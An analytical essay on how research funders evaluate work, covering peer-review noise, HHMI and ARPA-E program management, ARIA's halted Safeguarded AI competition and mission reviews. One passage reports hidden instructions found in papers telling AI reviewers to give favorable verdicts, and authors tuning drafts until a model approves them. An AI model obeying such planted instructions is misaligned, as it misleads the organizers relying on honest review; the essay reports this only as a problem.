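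Boudreau thinks readers often draw too much from this famous experiment. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so eight rejections out of nine is close to what a second random draw would produce. The articles were also a few years older by then, and invented affiliations such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential" may have seemed worse than obscure.

Later experiments give stronger evidence that reviewers are influenced by knowing who wrote the work. Boudreau counts about 18 experiments on hiding authors' identities, more than on any other change to review. Hiding names consistently changes how reviewers behave, but it makes them harsher in some settings and more lenient in others. A reviewer who can't tell whether a result is right may reasonably take the author's record into account. But that record consists largely of earlier publications, grants and jobs, so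 using it defeats the purpose for an organization trying to avoid relying on its indicators.

Reviewers may also be tempted to judge a paper by the reputation of the journal or conference that published it. In the NeurIPS experiment, two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Each paper had about a 23% chance of acceptance by a given committee, rising to about 49% if the other committee had accepted it. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of quality, but a promotion committee that counts accepted papers without reading them is relying heavily on luck. It can reduce this problem by asking candidates for a few pieces of their best work and asking reviewers to write down what each piece established before they look at where it appeared.

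### Giving the work time

Some valuable work looks like failure at its first review. If reviews come too soon, researchers have reason to choose projects that will reliably produce something by the next one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, chooses investigators for who they are, not for a particular project, as Boudreau notes. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years (the term is now seven), treated the first renewal leniently, and gave those it did not renew two more years of reduced funding. By contrast, the usual NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project, and ended abruptly if reviewers didn't renew it.

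In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and typically depended on NIH grants. They weighted the second group so that its members' records resembled those of the Hughes investigators before their appointment. After appointment, the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect both results from people who take greater risks.

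The weighting can adjust only for what is in the records. If the institute's selectors recognized promise that was not in the records, some of the gap comes from their good judgment and not from the terms of the appointment. The investigators also had more generous funding. The study therefore supports the combination of careful selection, money, long terms and tolerance of early failure, but it can't show how much each part contributed.

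Researchers can also explain their work in writing, which gives reviewers information that the numbers leave out. In a 2019 experiment, the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that narrative reports reduced both people's tendency to mistake a measure for the real goal and the actions they took to raise the measure at the goal's expense (*Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*). A researcher who spent a month discovering that a problem was not worth solving can explain why in a report, while a count of results would show nothing. But reports also favor people who write persuasively, so reviewers should check some of the claims against the work.

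Organizations can also review work after a delay. The forum LessWrong, where alignment researchers publish much of their informal work, has done this every year since the end of 2019, when it reviewed posts from 2018. Users nominate posts that are at least about a year old, review how well they have held up, and vote on them. By then they can see whether an argument survived criticism and whether anyone built on it, which a reviewer in the first week could only guess.

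Delay doesn't remove every proxy, because voters still know which posts were popular and who wrote them. A good post that few people read at the time may never be nominated. Voters also come from one community and may share its mistakes. To find out what the delay adds, the forum could ask reviewers to score a random sample of posts on publication and ask different reviewers to score the same posts a year later. If the later reviewers agreed with one another much more than the first group did, even with names and vote counts hidden, the extra year probably gave them better evidence.

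A review a year later comes too late to decide this year's funding, but it can still affect what people work on now if they expect it to count. A researcher who knows that someone will reread her work also has more reason to check it.

### Reviews written by AI

Conference reviewers increasingly use AI to write their reviews. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues (2024) that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share has probably grown since. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had analyzed reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and estimated that AI had written about 21% of them entirely. That figure is uncertain because detection software makes mistakes and the company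 benefits from public concern about AI-written text.

An AI-written review may be better than a hurried human one at some tasks. Boudreau expects automation to be most useful for filtering, because catching many basic errors, such as those that reviewers of the fake medical paper missed, doesn't require knowledge at the frontier of a field. He thinks ranking good work will remain much harder to automate.

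Reviews from the same model are not independent, however. If three of a paper's four reviewers paste it into the same model, the organizers have closer to two opinions than four, and any bias in the model will count three times. The formula for pooled reliability then overstates how much the extra reviews help. Reviewers would also agree more, so the usual statistics would make the review process look better.

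This complicates the best recent evidence on whether review has become less consistent. Huang used public scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate how often two ICLR committees would disagree, and found no clear trend. If reviewers were relying on the same models, that could hide part of any increase in noise. Even without AI, Huang's method somewhat overstates consistency, because it uses scores from after the reviewers' discussion and treats their convergence as evidence about the paper.

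AI-written reviews are also easier to game. An author can run a draft through a popular model and revise it until the model gives it a favorable review. In July 2025, Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers for AI reviewers to give a favorable verdict. A group that wants a model's help can openly use it as an additional reviewer and ask the human reviewers to submit their scores before they see its review.

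## Program managers with authority to choose and stop projects

Reviewers can report that a project serves no purpose, but they usually can't end it. A funder that averages their scores may also overrule the one reviewer who saw something the others missed. An organization can instead give one informed person the power to choose, steer and stop projects. The best-known example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. It hires scientists and engineers for short terms as program managers, who may ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it.

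### How the DARPA model works

In 2009 the US Department of Energy opened a close copy of DARPA called ARPA-E, which calls its managers program directors. Its procedure is easier to study than DARPA's because ARPA-E also collects outside reviews of every full proposal. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, describe how it selects projects, and the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) covers the rules for managing and ending them. The steps are:

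1. The agency hires a technical expert for three years. It can renew the term, but the job doesn't lead to a lifelong career there.
2. The expert designs a program around a specific technical target and defends the idea to colleagues.
3. The agency invites short concept papers. Outside experts review them, and the agency encourages some of the applicants to submit full proposals.
4. Another set of outside experts scores each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact, scientific merit, team and management plan. Applicants can reply to the comments.
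5. The program director recommends which proposals to fund and can depart from the scores. The head of the agency makes the formal decision and nearly always agrees.
6. Each team works to agreed milestones. The program director can change a project's milestones, budget and timetable, and recommends ending it if it fails to meet expectations.

DARPA also has a standard set of questions for examining a program idea. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the mid-1970s, expected people to answer them. What are you trying to do, stated without jargon? How do people do it today, and what are the limits? What is new in your approach, and why might it succeed? Who cares, and what difference would success make? What are the risks, the cost and the time needed? Which midway and final tests will show whether it worked?

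ARPA-E's 2010 program on batteries for electric cars had a clear purpose and targets that would show whether it had failed. Lithium-ion battery systems then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. The program aimed for $250, with at least 200 watt-hours of energy per kilogram. Success would bring more electric cars, lower oil imports and lower emissions.

Each part of the model is supposed to keep measures from replacing the mission, and each can fail.

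| Part | How it should protect the mission | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited term | The director has no long career at the agency to protect by making safe choices | She favors work that will produce something before she leaves |
| Technical target | Everyone knows what the program is for, and it ends | Teams reach the target in a way that is useless in practice |
| Heilmeier's questions | The director has to connect the work to something people need | People learn to write answers that sound right |
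| Advisory reviews | Applicants gain less from polishing a proposal until nobody objects | Applicants try to please the director instead |
| Milestones | Problems come to light early | Teams negotiate easy milestones |
| Termination | Work that serves no purpose stops, even if it scores well | The director protects projects she chose herself |

The technical target and the milestones are themselves measures, and funding depends on them. A battery could meet its cost and weight targets but be useless in a car because it wears out in a month. The model keeps these high-stakes measures but relies on a program manager who understands the work to notice when a team is meeting a milestone without making progress, or missing one for a good reason.

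### Which proposals program directors choose

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. Each proposal had three reviews on average, and program directors selected 31% of the proposals. For projects that had finished by the end of 2015, Goldstein and Kearney worked out what would have happened if the agency had funded the proposals with the highest mean scores. If a program selected nine proposals, for example, they set the cutoff at the ninth-highest mean score. They called a selected proposal below the cutoff "promoted".

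Of the 165 completed projects, 55% were promoted. If directors had ignored the reviews, that share would have been closer to 69%, the overall rejection rate. Each extra point in a proposal's mean score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, but mean scores explained only a small part of the directors' choices.

ARPA-E directors particularly liked proposals with a champion, a reviewer who rated the proposal highly. Suppose one proposal scores 5, 3 and 1, and another scores 3, 3 and 3. Both have a mean and a median of 3, so a funder that ranks proposals by either would treat them as equal. A funder that wants to avoid strong objections would choose the second. Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that an ARPA-E director would be more likely to choose the first, by 27 percentage points based on the mean and spread of the scores, or by 18 points based on the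 median, highest and lowest scores.

These figures are rough, because reviewers seldom disagreed that much. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a high top score became stronger. The directors seem to have wanted a reviewer who strongly supported the proposal, rather than disagreement itself, and a low score from another reviewer didn't deter them.

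Letting a director act on the one opinion that differs could help when most reviewers share a dislike of unfamiliar ideas. But the reviewer in favor may be a friend of the applicant, or may have missed a flaw that the others found. Directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they sometimes gave less weight to a reviewer who worked far from the topic or who scored everything harshly, adjustments that a plain average of the scores leaves out.

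The reviewers' comments provide weaker evidence that directors looked for new ideas. Among proposals with the same mean score, those that reviewers called "creative" were more likely to win funding. If one of three reviewers used the word, the estimated probability of funding was about 13 percentage points higher. But Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so one strong result could be due to chance, and "novel" and "innovative" had no significant effect after accounting for the score.

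Directors can also consider how projects fit together, which a reviewer who has read only a few of the proposals can't do. Suppose a program can fund five projects. The five with the best scores all use the same approach, which has a 20% chance of working, so they succeed or fail together. Five others use different approaches, each with an independent 15% chance. Funding the best-scoring five gives a 20% chance that at least one succeeds, while funding the other five gives a 56% chance. In interviews, ARPA-E staff said they wanted a variety of approaches for this reason. The battery program funded work on new anode materials, manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium.

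### Whether the chosen projects did well

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on short-term outcomes. Of all 165 projects, 45% produced at least one publication, 42% at least one patent application, and 32% some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with others in the same program, controlling for award size and organization type. Promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to publish, 2.6 points more likely to apply for a patent, and 3.1 points more likely to attract commercial interest. None of these differences was statistically significant.

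With only 165 projects, the study could have missed large differences. The margin of error for publications, for example, runs from about 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely. When Goldstein and Kearney repeated the analysis using each proposal's lowest score to decide which projects were promoted, promoted projects were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. They ran 15 such tests, so this result may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to dismiss a harsh review.

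The study also can't show whether the directors' choices turned out better than funding the highest-scoring proposals would have. Suppose a director can fund ten projects, and she replaces five of the ten highest-scoring proposals with lower-scoring ones. Judging her decision requires knowing how the five she turned down would have done. Nobody funded those, so Goldstein and Kearney could only compare the five she promoted with the five that both she and the reviewers liked. An agency could find out by setting aside some money for high-scoring proposals that its directors reject, choosing among them by lottery, and following all the projects for a decade.

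Publications, patents and investment are also the kind of indicator the model is meant to avoid relying on. ARPA-E's mission is to transform the energy system, which would take decades. If a few projects out of hundreds produce most of the benefit, the number that produced a paper is weak evidence of whether the directors found them. Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge this, and mention DARPA's early support for research that led to the internet and GPS. Such examples show that the model can produce enormous successes, but not how often, because people remember the successes.

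A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reached a cautiously favorable conclusion about ARPA-E. It identified three features that help the agency: a director who keeps staff empowered, program directors with real authority, and active management of projects. It cautioned that these create conditions for success but don't ensure it, and that it had data on only the agency's first six years. The committee also noted that because research results are hard to measure, evaluators tend to look at what is easier to observe, such as how an organization works. Its finding that ARPA-E has the features of an innovative organization is therefore indirect evidence about whether the agency achieves its mission.

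Goldstein and Kearney's analysis began as consulting work for the assessment, so their results and the committee's conclusion are not independent. Kearney also invests with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but the quantitative evidence for this way of choosing projects comes largely from one agency's early years and one team's work.

### Discretion without the rest of the model

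Evidence from the NIH is less favorable. The economist Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness of the US Census Bureau studied a prestigious NIH fellowship for recent doctoral graduates. They found that peer review predicted high-quality science and later research independence better than the discretion of agency staff did, according to the University of Kansas' *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020).

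NIH staff have a different kind of discretion. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, explain that outside reviewers first score the applications. Staff then weigh those with the best scores against the needs of their NIH institute, and the institute's director or a delegate makes the final decision. An institute may fund an application that fits its priorities over one with a better score. Nobody in this process designs a program around a technical target.

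Staff who choose people to serve an institute's priorities may pick some who are less likely to become independent researchers. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the staff have a different goal. The measure of independence may also favor peer review. In the 2023 study, Heggeness and colleagues counted people as independent if they later applied for or won one of the NIH's main research grants. Peer reviewers score those applications too, so someone who impressed reviewers once may well impress them again. The fellowship itself raised the chance of winning such a grant by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, so a study of who chooses best has to separate the effect of good selection from the effect of the money.

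Giving officials discretion may also have little effect because they don't use it. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let program officers make small, short grants for exploratory research without outside review. They could commit up to 5% of the agency's funds this way, according to the Good Science Project, a group that writes about government research funding. They used about 0.6%, even though an evaluation judged the grants highly successful. The NSF replaced the scheme in 2009, but in 2014 *Science* reported that officers were spending only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted on the new exploratory grants. In 2021 they made fewer of these grants than in any year since the new scheme was fully running.

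The officials who spoke to *Science* thought that many officers were uncomfortable funding work without outside review. The Good Science Project's explanation is that an officer who skips review takes a personal risk, because a colleague can cast doubt on the decision just by asking whether people in the field might be skeptical. Officers may also have had too few suitable ideas or too little time. A shortage of ideas seems less likely to explain an eightfold gap, but nobody tested the explanations against each other.

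Limited terms might make officials bolder, because people who will soon leave have less to lose from colleagues' disapproval. But many NSF program officers are also academics on temporary assignments, so a short term is probably not enough. ARPA-E's directors worked in an agency that expected them to take risks. If that expectation explains the difference between the two agencies, leaders who want staff to use their judgment have to ask them about their unusual grants as well as their failed ones.

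### Stopping a competition at ARIA

Choosing unusual projects is easier to justify if someone will stop the ones that don't work. Suppose a funder has £20 million, and each project costs £1 million a year for two years and has a 20% chance of success. If the funder never stops a project, it can pay for ten and expect two successes. If a manager can tell after one year which projects will fail, the funder can start nearly 17 with the same money and expect 3.3 successes. If she misjudges a quarter of the good projects and a quarter of the bad ones, the expected number falls to 2.2. If she misjudges more than about 31% of each, the funder would do better if it never stopped any.

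Few studies show how well managers make these decisions. ARPA-E's completed projects lasted 2.7 years on average, compared with 2.2 years in the original plans, and received about 11% more money than initially awarded. Its directors may still have cut some of these projects short.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors money and autonomy to design and run research programs, including the power to stop projects. One of them, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, led a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024. He wanted to keep powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, for uses such as running critical infrastructure. If this worked, the program aimed to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through these "gatekeeper" systems.

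The program had three parts. One built mathematical tools, another would adapt frontier AI to use them, and the third would apply the results in industry. For the AI part, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit organization. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals. ARIA then opened the competition to everyone with *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call published on 25 June with a deadline of 1 October. Applicants had to submit 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders had conditionally promised at least £3.6 million.

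The call asked applicants to propose numerical metrics for each technical objective, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them, and predict how far the metrics would rise over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. Without that prediction, the program could have looked successful while achieving little. If ordinary AI models were improving quickly, the winning team's numbers would rise whether or not its own work made any difference.

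Dalrymple lost confidence in the competition because of general improvement in AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, he said that every frontier model in the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million would pay for would soon arrive anyway. He told two colleagues that the program would more likely than not select no team.

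ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive, Ilan Gur, when they called him. Dalrymple recalled this happening very close to the application deadline, so they probably decided some weeks before the interview.

Dalrymple had the authority to recommend stopping the competition and already expected it to fail, but he said it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon it so late. He had been following the procedure because it was under way. A colleague outside the program had to suggest stopping, and could do so only because Dalrymple had openly admitted his doubts.

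ARIA then moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and cancelled a planned second round of funding for industrial applications, though the teams it was already funding could finish their work. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before it began, replaced him as director. ARIA announced these changes on its *Safeguarded AI* page, where it said that rapid AI progress had disproved one of the program's assumptions, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

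The new plan appeared in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the program also changed its plan because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, by using AI to write software mathematically proven to work as intended. She also listed questions the program would keep revisiting, including whether methods for aligning AI would continue to work as models improved.

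It is hard to tell whether this was the right decision, since nobody will see what the £18 million would have achieved. Teams had spent months preparing proposals for a competition that was then stopped, and researchers may hesitate to enter the agency's next large one. But if Dalrymple's forecast was right, finishing the competition would have used staff time only to fund nobody, or the agency might have felt pressure to fund a team because it had come so far.

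The move to cybersecurity could also be a mild form of goal displacement. Dalrymple gave two reasons for choosing information technology: it gives faster feedback, which matters if AI will change society soon, and people will need tools to oversee AI systems that do long research tasks on their own. Fast feedback is useful, but it also draws programs toward work that can show results quickly. The original mission was to change how people deploy powerful AI, and verified software could succeed completely without doing that. To the program's credit, Ammann stated openly which aim had become less likely and why, so others can judge whether the new aim is a good substitute.

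The new funding calls include two safeguards. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break the software they build. DARPA ran a similar test in an earlier program, with attackers making sustained attempts to break into systems running verified software, including a manned helicopter. A team would find it harder to game an opponent than a fixed list of tests. ARIA also says it may make no awards in a round, which would make it easier for a director to reject every proposal without stopping the competition.

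### What the agency itself counts

The heads of an agency can use indicators to judge the agency without applying them to its directors. The objectives in ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) include launching the first funding calls for seven new programs, and the agency launched them for eight. The same objective set targets for the diversity of the people involved in developing the programs. Six of the eight programs met the gender target, and three met the geography target.

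Launches are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure whether the programs were good ideas. A director who spends a year exploring a field and decides that it doesn't need a program may have saved millions of pounds, but her decision lowers the count. Stopping a competition doesn't count toward the objective either. Nothing in the report shows that anyone launched a weak program to reach the target. Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026, wrote in the report that launches and committed funds alone can't measure the agency's potential. The target could also help a young agency get started, but it would become riskier if ARIA kept it after its portfolio was full.

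ARIA's approach to its budget helps protect its mission. It was allowed to spend £184 million in 2025–26 and spent £152 million. It says it doesn't try to spend up to the limit because its managers adjust funding as evidence arrives. Many public bodies hurry to spend their full allocation before the year ends, for fear of getting less the next year. If ministers treated ARIA's underspending as a failure, its directors would have a reason to keep weak projects going.

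### One person's mistakes

A program director is a single judge, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest how unreliable a single judge of research can be. A director has more information than a conference reviewer, including the outside reviews, the applicants' replies and a view of the whole program. But no other judges offset her blind spots. If she wrongly believes that an approach is hopeless, she may not fund any project that could prove her wrong.

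ARPA-E's main protection is internal criticism. Former directors told the National Academies' committee that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. The agency requires all its directors to be in the office together twice a month, partly so that they can question one another's plans. Having many directors also helps, because one may fund what another would dismiss. Some directors said they mixed safe and risky projects, while others preferred risky ones throughout. Thirty directors who disagree produce a more varied portfolio than a single committee does, but an applicant whose work falls within only one director's field still depends on that person.

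Regular turnover brings in new ideas and limits the damage from a poor director, but it also means that directors can leave before their projects end. Suppose a director on a three-year term takes a year to design a program and choose its projects. If the typical project lasts 2.7 years, as at ARPA-E, it ends more than eight months after she leaves. Her successor has to judge work that he didn't choose and may not care about. ARIA avoided much of this problem by promoting Ammann, who knew the program well, but someone who helped write the original plan may also share its assumptions. ARIA relies so heavily on its directors that another program, on how institutions make decisions about complex problems, is on hold while its director is on extended leave.

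### Favoritism and political control

Managers who can overrule reviewers can also use that power to favor people they know. Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating science funding*, analyzed 4,488 applications to a 2017 grant competition in Kazakhstan. Anonymous experts scored the applications, then open panels of local science managers made the final choice. The scores explained little of who won, and organizational closeness to the decision-makers mattered most. Having a panel decide therefore doesn't prevent favoritism if all its members have the same connections.

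Discretion can also produce unequal results unintentionally. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* describes awards that NIH institutes made to applications with mediocre scores, between the 35th and 59th percentiles. In one sample, about 119 such awards went to white lead researchers and none to Black ones. Black researchers submit only about 1.5% of applications, so equal treatment might have produced about two awards, and chance alone could explain why there were none. The numbers are too small to prove bias in these decisions, but an agency should keep records of such exceptions so that it can check them for bias.

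Discretion also depends on who can overrule the manager. Congress created a research agency for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and modeled its powers on DARPA's. In testimony to Congress in 2007, William Bonvillian said that the department had never allowed the agency autonomy, and that budget and policy officials effectively made all its investment and award decisions. The agency had $38 million that year, compared with DARPA's $3.1 billion. When Congress set up ARPA-E, it gave the agency its own budget line, exempted it from many hiring rules, and had its head report directly to the energy secretary. These rules protect ARPA-E from the rest of the Energy Department, but not from the president, who appoints its head.

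American presidents have usually left decisions about individual grants to agency staff. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires senior political appointees to review agencies' new funding announcements and discretionary grants. Awards must advance the president's policy priorities where relevant, and appointees must treat peer review as advice only. The order also requires agencies to write grant terms that let them cancel awards that no longer fit their priorities. Earlier that year the NIH had cancelled more than a thousand grants, many because of their subject, and the Supreme Court let the cancellations stand while the lawsuits continued. In November the NIH announced that from 2026 its institutes would stop using fixed cutoffs based on review scores.

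Formally, this resembles the DARPA model, in which reviews are advisory and an official can depart from them and end projects. But the order gives that power to people chosen for their loyalty to an administration's goals rather than for their technical knowledge, and it ties decisions to priorities that can change with an election. A program director who stops a battery project can point to the milestone it missed, but an appointee can cancel a grant because priorities have changed, without any evidence about the research.

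An agency can make such control easier to detect by asking anyone who overrules the reviewers or ends a project to write down the reason at the time, and by publishing the reasons later. Outsiders could then check how often the reasons refer to the program's stated target, how often friends of the decision-makers benefit, and whether the standards change from year to year.

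## Scheduled reviews of the mission

ARIA stopped its £18 million competition because a colleague happened to ask whether to end it. An organization with scheduled mission reviews asks that question on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has doubts. Reviewers check whether the current work and measures still serve the mission, and they can change or stop those that don't.

### The parts of a review

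Suppose a charity gives books to young children to help them learn to read. In a progress report, its staff compare what they did with what they planned. They could truthfully report giving out 40,000 books, 10% more than planned, even if no child had opened one. For a mission review, they would need five things.

| Part | What the charity would prepare |
| --- | --- |
| A written mission | Children in the town who read poorly at seven read well by nine |
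| The reasoning that connects the work to the mission | Families receive the books, they read them with their children, the children start reading more, and their reading improves |
| Evidence that would break a link | Most families never open the books, or children who received them read no better than similar children who didn't |
| A stopping rule set in advance | If fewer than a third of families have used the books after six months, deliveries end |
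| Someone with the power to act | A director who can end deliveries and spend the money on tutoring |

Writing out the reasoning shows how much has to go right. If each of the four steps has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 41%.

The staff should first check the link that takes the least time to check relative to its chance of being broken. Suppose it takes one month to find out whether the books arrive, with a 10% chance that they don't, and two months to find out whether families read them, with a 50% chance that they don't. If the staff start with deliveries, they will probably need the second check too, so finding a broken link or clearing both takes 2.8 months on average. If they start with reading, it takes 2.5 months. Starting with deliveries is tempting because that check is quick and likely to bring good news.

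A charity should set its rule for stopping a project before the results arrive, because people who have worked on a project for years can usually explain away a disappointing result. The director could still overrule the rule, provided she writes down her reason.

How often to hold reviews depends on how quickly work loses its connection to the mission. Suppose a review costs c weeks of work, reviews happen every T weeks, and a project goes wrong at a rate of λ per week. Once it has gone wrong, the work is worthless until the next review, which is about T/2 weeks away on average. The share of time lost is then roughly:

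time lost = c/T + λT/2

An organization loses the least time to reviews and to projects that have gone wrong unnoticed when the interval between reviews is T = √(2c/λ), where c is the time a review takes and λ is the rate at which projects go wrong. If a review takes one week and a project goes wrong about once every two years, the best interval is about 14 weeks, and the organization loses about 14% of its time. With annual reviews, it would lose about a quarter. If projects go wrong only once a decade, the best interval is about 32 weeks. The formula doesn't account for the risk that frequent reviews may lead researchers to avoid work that looks like failure at first.

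### Choosing the strategy or only discussing it

Taking part in a review might also make people less likely to mistake a measure for the mission. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who chose a company's strategy showed less surrogation when they worked with measures of it. Deliberating about the strategy, a key part of choosing one, did not reduce surrogation, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that making the choice appeared to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation.

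If this holds outside the laboratory, a staff retreat where everyone discusses the mission and the chief executive then decides will do little for the staff. The result also casts some doubt on one explanation for the benefits of flexible measurement in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, that asking managers whether a measure still fits is enough to remind them of what it stands for. The two experiments don't directly conflict, because managers with a flexible system also had a kind of choice in being able to change their measures.

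One experiment isn't enough to establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts, and failing to find an effect of deliberation doesn't prove that there is none. People who picked a strategy themselves may also be slower to admit that it has failed, a drawback the researchers were not looking for. A reasonable compromise is for leaders to keep the mission fixed and let each team choose how to serve it, while someone who had no part in the choice examines the evidence.

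### Judging projects and people at different times

The people under review often produce the evidence that reviewers depend on. *Hyperopic Search* (Ganz, 2020) analyzes a mathematical model of an organization that runs small experiments to test new strategies before committing to them. The organization also uses the results to judge the managers who would carry out the strategies. In the model, these two uses are incompatible because a manager who fears replacement after a poor result designs the experiment to be as likely as possible to succeed, which makes it much less useful as evidence.

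Suppose, to simplify, that half of all new strategies are good. The organization gains one unit from adopting a good one and loses one unit from adopting a bad one. The manager can choose between two tests.

| | Demanding test | Easy test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a good strategy passes | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that a bad strategy passes | 20% | 85% |
| Chance of passing overall | 50% | 90% |
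| Chance that a strategy that passed is good | 80% | 53% |
| Average gain from adopting strategies that pass | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A manager who will lose her job if the strategy fails chooses the easy test, and the organization loses five sixths of what it could have gained. She can do this without falsifying any figures in her report.

Ganz finds that an organization can solve the problem by committing in advance to a rule for evaluating and replacing managers, provided that it can observe the design of their experiments as well as the results. In the example, it could promise to keep any manager who runs the demanding test. If it can't observe the design, a pass on the demanding test looks the same as a pass on the easy one. The organization then has to either replace some good managers to get useful experiments, or keep some bad ones so that managers don't fear a poor result. Ganz finds that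 replacing some good managers works better when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is high, it is best to promise to keep managers whatever the result.

He derives these results from a model and does not test them on real organizations. Still, much research is highly uncertain, so a research organization that can't judge the design of its experiments probably has more reason to protect its managers than to replace them. It can make designs easier to observe by asking for a written plan before each experiment starts, but the plan helps only if a reader knows enough to recognize an easy test.

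An organization should judge projects and people at separate times. It could review projects in the spring and decide on promotions in the autumn, with different people doing each. People will still remember the spring review in the autumn, so promotion decisions should credit a project leader for testing her project rigorously and reporting the result accurately, even if the result was that the project should end.

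### The Nature Conservancy's "bucks and acres"

According to *Measuring what matters in nonprofits* (Sawhill and Williamson, 2001), the Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity, had a clear mission for 50 years, which was to preserve the diversity of plants and animals by protecting the habitats of rare species. For most of its history, however, it judged its success by its annual donations and the number of acres it protected, which its staff called "bucks and acres".

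The Conservancy's acreage and donation totals could both rise while rare species declined. Protecting a habitat can mean restoring its natural processes, for example by letting wildfires or floods return, and acreage is a poor measure of whether this is working. Counting donations favored projects that appealed to donors, even if they did little for the mission. The Conservancy wanted to choose land for its scientific value rather than its scenery or closeness to a big city.

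In 1996 the Conservancy decided to abandon the two measures. It spent several years trying alternatives, including one with 98 metrics. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sawhill and Williamson recommend three types of metrics for nonprofits: the resources they raise, the activities of their staff, and their success in achieving the mission. Most nonprofits already have some version of the first two, which are much like bucks and acres, but the third is much harder to create.

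Sawhill and Williamson suggest three ways to create it. An organization can define its mission in terms it can count, pay for research to show that its methods work, or set small, concrete goals that imply success on a larger scale. The research tests a link in the chain of reasoning. If the book charity showed that reading with a parent improves children's reading, it could reasonably count the families who do it, at least until conditions changed.

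Sawhill had led the Conservancy and Williamson was its communications director, so they were describing their own organization's reform. Their account is evidence that leaders can recognize when their measures have drifted from the mission and replace them. It doesn't show that rare species did better afterward.

People outside the organization kept using the old measures. When Sawhill died in 2000, High Country News' *Remembering an establishment revolutionary* cited the Conservancy's 1.1 million members, its annual revenue of $780 million and the land it held. Philanthropy Roundtable later cited its revenue of nearly $1 billion in 2015 and its 120 million acres under long-term protection. Leaders who depend on donations have a reason to keep such figures rising, whatever measures they use internally.

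### Reviews required by American law

Under the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, determines each year whether American federal agencies have met their performance goals. An agency that misses them has to submit an improvement plan. If it misses them three years in a row, the office has to send Congress recommendations, which can include ending a program or cutting its budget. The office's guidance also asks agencies to review their progress on each strategic objective every year.

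These rules provide two parts of a mission review, a fixed date and consequences. But an agency faces consequences only when it misses a goal, not when it meets one that no longer serves its mission. Agencies also help set their own goals, so they may choose easy ones. The annual review of strategic objectives is a better opportunity to ask whether a program still makes sense, as long as officials can admit problems without triggering the penalties.

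### How a Google DeepMind team changed direction

In 2025 a research team at Google DeepMind changed its goal after testing an assumption behind its work. The team studies mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does by examining the computations inside it. It had hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely, partly because this might help make advanced AI safe.

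Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, separate neural networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally, each item corresponds to a concept people can understand. Researchers scored autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity using only a few items. The team improved these scores, but none of its autoencoders reconstructed the activity perfectly, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow people to do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls that he learned little in the first half of 2024.

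The team then asked what people could do with autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the technique would eventually help with ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests because people outside interpretability care about it and because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. A detector built from a few understandable concepts seemed less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples, so it should cope better with unfamiliar requests.

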